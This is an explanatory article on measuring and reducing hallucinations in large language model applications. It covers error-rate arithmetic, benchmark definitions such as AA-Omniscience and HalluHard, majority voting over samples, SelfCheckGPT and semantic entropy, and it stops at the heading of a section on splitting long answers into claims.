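# Techniques for reducing hallucinations in applications built on large language models

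## What a hallucination is and how a reduction is measured

A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of other text. Applications built on these models, from customer-support assistants to legal research tools, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as true answers. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Developers can make them rarer by drawing several answers to one question and comparing them, having a second model grade the answer, scoring the first model's confidence and withholding doubtful answers, or training the model further. How much these methods appear to help depends on what researchers count as a hallucination and what they divide that count by.

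### Two things to check a claim against

A model hallucinates when it makes a plausible statement that is false or that its source material does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know.

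An answer can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. Suppose a shop gives its support assistant a returns policy that allows 30 days, but the policy is out of date and the shop now allows 60. If the assistant tells a customer 60 days, the answer is true but the policy doesn't support it, whereas 30 days would be fully supported but false. A checker that compares answers with the policy will therefore reject the correct answer and let the outdated one through.

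*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines an in-context hallucination as a claim that the supplied text does not support, and an in-parameter hallucination as a claim that contradicts what the model absorbed in training (parameters are the numbers inside the model that training sets). Researchers can't directly look up what a model has absorbed, so they mostly test in-parameter claims against facts about the world. The paper's definition excludes some related failures, such as a search that fetches irrelevant pages or a reasoning error like 1 + 1 = 3. These distinctions matter to developers because checking an answer against a document doesn't help if the search fetched the wrong document.

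### Why models guess

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and each answer is called a sample. No step in this process looks up a fact. After the words "was born on", for example, the program draws a date whether the model puts almost all the probability on one date or spreads it evenly over all possible dates.

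Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, tunes these probabilities to match a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leaves errors even if the text contains none. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday that its training text lacked. A method devised by Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find many more. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof covers an idealised case, in which the facts are random and independent and the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and it applies to the model before any later training that teaches it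 to decline to answer. It also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear often in the text, but they are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which are also repeated. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

Fan and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they used the same question templates to ask models about two kinds of artworks and research papers. Some were invented, and others were real but obscure, such as work by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real. They suspect that an obscure item leaves enough trace in the training text to give a guess some chance of being right, while an invented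 one leaves none. The evidence is only suggestive, since the experiment used 50 questions per category. Later training reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate it, partly because most benchmarks score a lucky guess higher than "I don't know".

### Catching an error and removing it

An application can intervene before or after the model writes an answer. Beforehand, the developer can change the generator, the model that writes the answer the user would see. Fine-tuning does this by training the model further on chosen examples or rewards. The developer can also leave the generator unchanged and use retrieval, which fetches documents for it to answer from. Afterward, the application can check the answer and then deliver it, withhold it, have the generator try again, or pass the question to a person.

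A detector reduces hallucinations only when a score past some threshold triggers an action. If a team scores every answer for risk but still delivers them all, users read the same falsehoods as before. Each possible action has a drawback. Withholding an answer leaves the user without one, a second attempt requires another call to the model and may also be wrong, and human review costs more than either. A paper that reports only how well a detector spots hallucinations has therefore not reported a reduction, though with the right numbers a reader can often calculate one.

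### A worked example with 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, an error rate of 30%. A checker then flags 240 of the wrong answers (80%) and 105 of the right ones (15%), which are false alarms. The application withholds every flagged answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 595 | 60 | 655 |
| Withheld | 105 | 240 | 345 |
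| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Coverage, the share of questions the system answers rather than withholds, falls from 100% to 65.5%. Of the 655 answers that reach users, 60 are wrong, so the error rate among answered questions falls from 30% to 9.2%. This is a large improvement in what users read, but the system now withholds about a third of its answers, including 105 that were correct.

Whether the checker is worth using depends on how bad a wrong answer is. An error penalty expresses this as the number of points lost for a wrong answer, when a right answer earns 1 and an abstention (declining to answer) earns 0. The checker loses 105 right answers and avoids 240 wrong ones, so it raises the total score if the penalty exceeds 105/240, or about 0.44. The penalty may well be lower than that for a pub-quiz app, but it is surely far higher for drug doses.

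The same checker can stop being worthwhile when the generator improves. Suppose a newer model gets only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and the checker still catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 15% of right ones. It now stops 40 errors but also blocks about 143 good answers. Nearly four flags in five are false alarms, and the penalty has to exceed 3.6 for the checker to be worth using. The share of delivered answers that are wrong still falls, from 5% to about 1.2%. But a detector that was useful on the error-prone models of a few years ago may not be worth using on a current one, even if it tells right answers from wrong ones just as well as before.

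The figures of 80% and 15% apply at only one threshold. With a lower threshold, the checker would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the checker in the example gives only "flag" or "pass" instead of a score, its AUROC is 0.825. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, it flags only the wrong one with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. It flags both or passes both with probability 0.29, and these ties count as half, so the total is 0.68 + 0.29/2 = 0.825. AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on how many answers are wrong, but for the same reason developers cannot use it to work out how many wrong answers will get through.

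Calibration is a different property, the match between confidence and accuracy. Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups answers by similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the generator gave 90% confidence to 600 of its 1,000 answers and got 480 of them right (80%). It gave the other 400 answers 60% confidence and got 220 right (55%). The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

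A confidence score can have a small calibration error and still be useless for filtering. If a generator gave 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and attached "70%" to each, its calibration error would be zero. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A model can also be consistently overconfident and still rank its answers well, in which case the developer only has to pick a higher threshold.

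### What current models score

The most up-to-date figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual recall, a set of short questions in six fields, including law and software engineering. The model gets no documents or web search and is told to answer only if confident. A grader (a model that judges another model's answers) then sorts the answers into four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

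The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, and the company runs each of them once. In early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on its leaderboard, at 4% each. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, accordingly reported Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributed part of Argon's gain on Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index to reduced hallucination.

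Artificial Analysis calculates the 4% by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes incorrect, partially correct and unattempted ones. The figure is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that got half the questions right and had a rate of 4% would be wrong on 2 questions in every 100.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it answers most questions correctly. At its highest reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the leaderboard, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, which makes its hallucination rate about 57% (the published figures are rounded, so the true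 value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%). The third-lowest rate, after the two Google models, is 8%. It belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a small model that presumably declines most of the many questions it can't answer.

A model can also get worse on this rate without getting worse overall. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, against 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. But accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, and wrong answers rose by about the same amount as a share of all questions, from roughly 22% to 24%. The newer model attempted more questions, and the two models' net scores were level.

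For the generator in the worked example, the same formula gives a hallucination rate of 100% before the check, because the generator answers everything and every question it does not get right is a wrong answer. After the check, it has 60 wrong answers and 345 withheld ones, so the rate is 60/405, or 14.8%. The same check lowers the error rate from 30% to 9.2%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible score, so the rate means little without the accuracy next to it. The net score has a milder version of this problem. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declines every question scores 0 on it, and when the benchmark launched in November 2025, that would have placed such a model fourth among 37, since only three of the 36 real models scored above zero.

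For the HalluHard benchmark, Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. The grader picks out individual claims, searches the web and fetches the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

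The rate in those three fields is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the grader could extract and verify. Claims in code are hard to check one at a time, so for coding Fan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all responses that install, import or call something that does not exist. Their headline figure is the simple average of the four fields' rates, so it combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

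On that average, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, and GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode went from 53.8% to 38.2%. (These models are about a year old, and newer ones would very likely do better.) The gain from search varies by subject. For Opus 4.5, the rate on medical guidelines fell from 85.6% to 29.2%, but in coding it rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Search also reduces invented references more than invented content, because the model often finds a real paper but attributes claims to it that it does not contain. On research questions, GPT-5.2 cited a missing or wrong source for 28.1% of claims without search and 6.4% with it, while the share of claims that their source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

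Fan and colleagues checked their grader against two human annotators on just over 120 claims from ten responses. The grader agreed with the annotators on 87.9% of the verdicts about content, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The grader's agreement is respectable for a task that took the annotators around ten hours, but the sample is small and covers only research questions, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

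| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by | Effect of declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among delivered answers | Wrong answers delivered | All answers delivered | The question drops out |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Incorrect answers | All questions not answered correctly | The rate falls, if the answer would have been wrong |
| HalluHard: law, research, medicine | Claims with a missing or unsupportive source | All claims the grader could verify | No claims, so nothing to count |
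| HalluHard: coding | Responses with a nonexistent package or function | All responses | Counts as a clean response |

So the 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and the 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search do not show that Google's model is seven times as reliable. Carbon's figure is a percentage of the short questions it failed to answer correctly, when it had no search and was explicitly allowed to decline. The figure for Opus 4.5 is mostly a percentage of the claims in long, cited answers to questions that Fan and colleagues chose for being hard even with search. Neither percentage can be converted into the other without also knowing how often the model declines, how many claims it makes per answer, and how many of its unsupported claims are true.

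## Taking a majority vote over several answers

One of the simplest ways to use several samples is to ask the same question repeatedly and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) for questions that take several steps to solve. The standard approach then was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples so that the model writes out its working before the answer. The program took the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), which gave one chain of working and one answer.

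A single mistake in a chain of reasoning can make its final answer wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The problem is to find how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two randomly sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, through different steps.

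### The 2022 experiment

The procedure needs no training and no second model:

1. Give the model the question after a few worked examples (eight for arithmetic).
2. Draw 40 samples, each with its own chain of working.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample, which follows the words "The answer is".
4. Count the answers and return the commonest one.

Wang and colleagues repeated this ten times and averaged the results. They tested four models, from UL2 (20 billion parameters) to PaLM (540 billion). The tasks were arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and small symbol puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

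| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

On GSM8K, voting over 40 chains of working per question instead of using one cut PaLM's wrong answers from 43.5% of questions to 25.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 chains, which usually gives most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its chain did no better than a plain count (74.1% accuracy against 74.4% for PaLM on GSM8K). Answers were more often correct when more of the samples agreed, so disagreement can also warn that an answer may be wrong.

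### Why a vote can beat a single answer

Suppose each answer to a question is right with probability 0.6, errors are independent, and all wrong answers are the same. A majority vote over five answers is right when at least three of them are right. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and that all five are right is 0.6⁵ = 0.078. These add up to 68%, compared with 60% for a single answer. If each answer is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 32%, compared with 40% for a single answer.

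Wrong answers need not be the same, though. If every wrong answer is different, two right answers out of five are enough to win.

| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of five, wrong answers all the same | Vote of five, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 93% |
| 40% | 32% | 71% |
| 20% | 6% | 34% |

Ties in the last column are broken at random. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give a more extreme example, a vote over nine answers drawn at random from 20 stored answers to one question, 8 of which are right. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all agree and 97.8% if they all differ. It is therefore impossible to tell how well voting would work from a log that records only whether each answer was right.

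Wang and colleagues expected correct reasoning chains to agree more often than incorrect ones. This is plausible for arithmetic, where the many possible mistakes lead to different numbers. But a shared misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly. More samples don't help then, because a larger vote only settles more firmly on the answer the model is most likely to give. If all the wrong answers coincide, increasing the number of votes from five to 41 raises accuracy to about 90% on a question the model gets right 60% of the time, but lowers it to about 10% on one it gets right 40% of the time.

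Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains, though on fewer questions, were larger. Both are small models without reasoning training and got most of the questions wrong, so the results apply to voting on questions beyond a model's competence, not to voting in general.

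Using different models can help, because they are less likely to share a misconception. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers from one model, Qwen3-235B. Consensus across several models beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points.

### Voting on free text

Counting works when the answer is a number or an option letter. Two correct paragraphs almost never match word for word, so a program that compares them exactly would find no majority. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) replaced the count with another call to the model. They drew eight samples, put them into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. In one example, where the question called for a list and no two lists were identical, the model chose the list whose items appeared most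 often in the others.

On GSM8K, where ordinary voting also works, the two methods performed almost equally well. With PaLM 2-L, having the model select an answer scored 90.2% and counting votes scored 90.4%, compared with 85.7% for greedy decoding. For free text, Chen and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model answers truthfully. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another model rated the answers, and its ratings match human judgements about 90–95% of the time, so the second gain in particular is tentative.

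The selecting model also counts unreliably. With 16 samples instead of eight, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and the selections matched the true majority less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that long prompts and imperfect counting caused this, and recommend about eight samples. The method also returns one sample unchanged, so a false sentence in the chosen answer reaches the user even if the other seven samples contradict it.

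### Stopping once the answers agree

When a question is easy, most of the samples in a fixed vote of 40 are unnecessary. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) draw one sample at a time and stop when the leading answer is at least 95% likely to be the one the model would give most often. For speed, they compare the leader only with the runner-up and assume beforehand that any split between the two is equally likely. Three matching answers in a row give a probability of 94%, and a fourth raises it to 97%. If one answer differs, the leader needs six votes. Across 17 datasets and three models, the rule needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

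In *Escape Sky-high Cost*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use an even simpler rule. They draw samples in groups of five (eight for harder maths) and stop as soon as all the answers in a group agree. On GSM8K, GPT-4 needed about 8 samples instead of 40 and had the same accuracy, 89.3%. But greedy decoding scored 87.7% with a single sample, so the vote still took about eight times as many samples to gain 1.6 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, groups agreed less often, and the average fell only from 64 samples to 42.

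Early stopping is slower than running all 40 samples in parallel, because the application has to wait for each batch before deciding whether to draw another. To avoid this delay, *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) proposes starting every sample at once and cutting off the unpromising ones.

None of these rules can distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that, for small models and votes of five, an ideal rule that voted only when voting helped would be 9% to 74% more accurate, in relative terms, than always voting, and would use only 23–30% of the computation. But applying that rule requires knowing the correct answers. Bahuguna tried a practical substitute, which accepts the leading answer if at least three-quarters of the first eight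 samples agree and otherwise votes over 64. Compared with always voting over 64, it used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, but accuracy stayed within 0.14 points, so it saved computation without preventing the harm from voting.

### Does voting still pay on reasoning models?

In 2022, models wrote a few lines of reasoning because the prompt included examples of it. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models make fewer mistakes, and each extra sample costs more to generate.

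Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one sample. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points, or one question, and used about 20 times as many tokens.

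Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful as a default. That seems right for most applications, although the gain looks larger when measured in errors. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99.6% removes four in five errors, and three samples are enough to remove three in five. A developer for whom errors are serious might well pay triple for that. The evidence is thin, however, since 2% of 500 problems is only ten errors. Loo also found that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 dipped beyond 15 samples, and attributes the drop to noise from the extra chains. But a model chose the most consistent answer in this test, so the drop may reflect the weakness at counting that Chen and colleagues found.

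In a larger experiment, voting helped less, and the gains were small for eight times the samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem from eight open-weight model configurations, including two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. Because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the four other benchmarks, it removed about 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'.

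Althoubi also checked whether wrong answers still differ from one another. With the smaller Qwen3 on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The rate rose in all ten such comparisons. By the arithmetic above, this should weaken voting, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model was mostly wrong from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Weighting votes by confidence didn't significantly beat a plain count here either, in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

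Voting over only a few answers can even lower accuracy. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three answers roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a commonsense test, and by 2.5 points on GPQA. Larger votes can be made to use fewer tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) combines early stopping with a filter that keeps only the most confident 10% of reasoning chains. It typically used 19–96% fewer tokens than an ordinary vote of the same accuracy, but in eight combinations of model and benchmark it failed to match that accuracy with fewer tokens.

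### Arithmetic and factual recall

Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model can solve by reasoning, but extra chains of reasoning offer no new way to reach a fact such as a person's birthday. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) prove that further computation by a fixed model can't add information about an arbitrary fact beyond what the model already contains. Voting can still help if the model's most likely answer is right but random sampling sometimes misses it.

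Early results on factual recall were fairly encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that voting raised PaLM's accuracy on HotpotQA from 28.9% to 33.8% when the model had no access to documents. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), increasing the number of votes in two steps raised accuracy on MATH from 32.8% to 35.8% and then to 38.3%, but accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions rose from 70.9% to 72.9% and then only to 73.1%.

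Zhao and colleagues ran the most relevant test. They gave five models without search two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, and took votes over 1, 5, 10 and 15 answers to each question. The accuracy of o3-mini didn't change even with 15 times the computation. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini gained about one point and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4, the most of any model.

Yet the share of questions answered wrongly fell for every model, by about 5 percentage points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model. Most of this reduction came from abstention. GPT-5 mini got some SimpleQA questions wrong with one sample but not with 15. The vote produced a correct answer to 26% of these questions and no answer to the other 74%. For Qwen3-8B, 97% became abstentions.

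The likely reason is that "I don't know" can win a vote. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to give that reply unless they were sure. Suppose 6 of 15 samples say "I don't know" and the other nine split evenly among three dates. Each date gets only three votes, so the application abstains. A single sample would have named a date 60% of the time. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds of the avoided errors became correct answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned more of these facts, since the questions resemble web searches and Google built the model.

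## Measuring disagreement between answers: semantic entropy

Majority voting uses several samples to choose an answer, but the disagreement among the samples is also useful. If ten answers to one question give ten different dates, at least nine are wrong, and the application may do better to withhold the answer than to return the vote's winner. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by meaning, so it works on free text, where a program can't just count matching answers. Researchers at the University of Oxford published its best-known test in *Nature* in 2024.

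### The forerunner: SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed an earlier method, *SelfCheckGPT*, for models that return text but no token probabilities. It compares each sentence of a text with fresh samples. They reasoned that facts a model has learned should recur across samples, while invented facts should change.

SelfCheckGPT used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then to generate 20 more samples for each. In the most accurate version of the method, a second model (ChatGPT) checks whether each sample supports a given sentence of the original passage. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's risk score is the average over the 20 samples. If the answer for a sentence about someone's birthplace is "no" for 17 samples and "yes" for three, the score is 0.85.

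Human annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues reported results as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. Flagging at random would score 73 for finding false sentences and 27 for finding true ones. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 and 67.1, compared with 83.2 and 54.0 for the average token probability in each sentence.

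Versions that need less computation came close. A small model trained to spot contradictions scored 92.5 and 66.1, and looking only for the sentence's rarest word across the samples scored 85.6 and 58.5. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised it to 0.86, so if an application has a good source document, checking against it is better than using more samples.

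The most accurate version takes about 160 calls to the checking model per passage, on top of generating the 20 samples, because it compares each sentence with every sample and the passages average eight sentences. It also gives each sentence a single score, even if the sentence contains both a true fact and a false one.

Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025), in *SelfCheckAgent*, repeated the test on the same biographies with GPT-4o as the checker, which scored 94.0 and 74.1. They also tried the method on GPT-4o's answers to 998 competition maths problems, about 14% of which were correct. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 94.9 for finding wrong answers but 30.6 for finding right ones. The 94.9 is less impressive than it looks because random flagging would have scored 86.

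### How semantic entropy works

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that random sampling can change it from one run to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D.

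The method has four steps:

1. Draw ten samples for the same question. (In the study, the model also wrote one answer with almost no randomness, and the researchers judged whether that answer was right.)
2. Group the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers, then scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
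4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where Σ means adding up over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because one answer can be more specific than another. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the other way round, so the two go into separate groups. The check also includes the question, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make these comparisons for sentence-length answers. To limit the number of comparisons, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

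Step 3 needs an adjustment, because multiplying token probabilities would give long answers very little weight. Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They note that this has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice. If the application doesn't have access to token probabilities, it can use the share of samples in each group instead. They call this variant discrete semantic entropy, and it performed about as well.

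Suppose ten samples name the year a bridge opened. Five give 1931, three give 1932 and two give 1937. The discrete variant assigns these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms of the sum are then 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so H = 1.03.

| How ten answers split | H | Equivalent number of equally likely meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0 | 1 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
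| All different | 2.30 | 10 |

The last column is *e* raised to the power H, which is easier to interpret than H. For example, an application that withheld answers with an entropy above 0.5 would deliver the answer in the first two cases and withhold it in the others.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, while the older approach, often called naive entropy, treats them by their exact wording. If all ten samples gave 1931 but each phrased it differently, semantic entropy would be 0, while an entropy that counted each wording as a separate answer would be 2.30, the same as for ten different years.

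Entropy also reflects how the minority answers are spread, which a majority vote ignores. A 6–4 split and a 6–1–1–1–1 split have the same winner with the same share, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. It isn't obvious that the second split should count as riskier, because it could come from a model that is mostly right but makes scattered mistakes, and a majority vote corrects scattered mistakes most easily.

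### What the *Nature* study found

Farquhar and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct, all open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary maths word problems). The models answered in one sentence and without reference passages, because these would have made the questions too easy. GPT-4 marked the answers against reference answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgements.

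They compared semantic entropy with naive entropy, P(True) and embedding regression. In P(True), the model is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether its main answer is true, and the score is the probability it gives to "true". The prompt includes up to 20 examples with known verdicts. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

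| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy could be smaller for larger models. Embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

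A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 is useful but still misses many wrong answers. In the earlier example, the generator gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that blocks 15% of right answers would catch about 54% of the wrong ones. The error rate among delivered answers would fall from 30% to about 19%, and coverage would be 73%. With naive entropy, which has an AUROC of 0.69, blocking the same share of right answers would lower the error rate only to about 24%. Real entropy scores don't follow bell curves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

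Farquhar and colleagues also directly measured accuracy after refusals. They ranked the questions by uncertainty, had the system refuse the most uncertain ones, and calculated its accuracy on the rest. They repeated this for different refusal rates and reported the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the average accuracy over all refusal rates. Semantic entropy also beat the alternatives on this measure when averaged over the five datasets.

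*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives more recent figures for one of the same models, Falcon-7B, and they are less uniform.

| Dataset | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, entropy over wordings | Average accuracy with refusals, semantic entropy | Average accuracy with refusals, entropy over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.831 | 0.655 | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.750 | 54.9% | 52.2% |
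| NQ-Open | 0.716 | 0.671 | 36.9% | 34.8% |
| SVAMP | 0.698 | 0.732 | 27.9% | 29.0% |
| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.665 | 25.1% | 25.7% |

The accuracy figures have standard deviations of about three percentage points, so only the gain on BioASQ is clearly larger than the noise. The accuracies are also low in absolute terms. Refusing to answer the most doubtful questions can't make a model accurate if it gets most questions wrong.

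Some errors come from the grouping step. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The answers were compatible, but the program put them in two groups and raised a false alarm. The program can also hide an error by grouping answers that differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the researchers' group, OATML, describes a case in which the model was asked what encephalitis inflames. It answered both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the program treated the two as equivalent. The post recommends inspecting real examples before using the method in a product.

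### Splitting a long answer into claims

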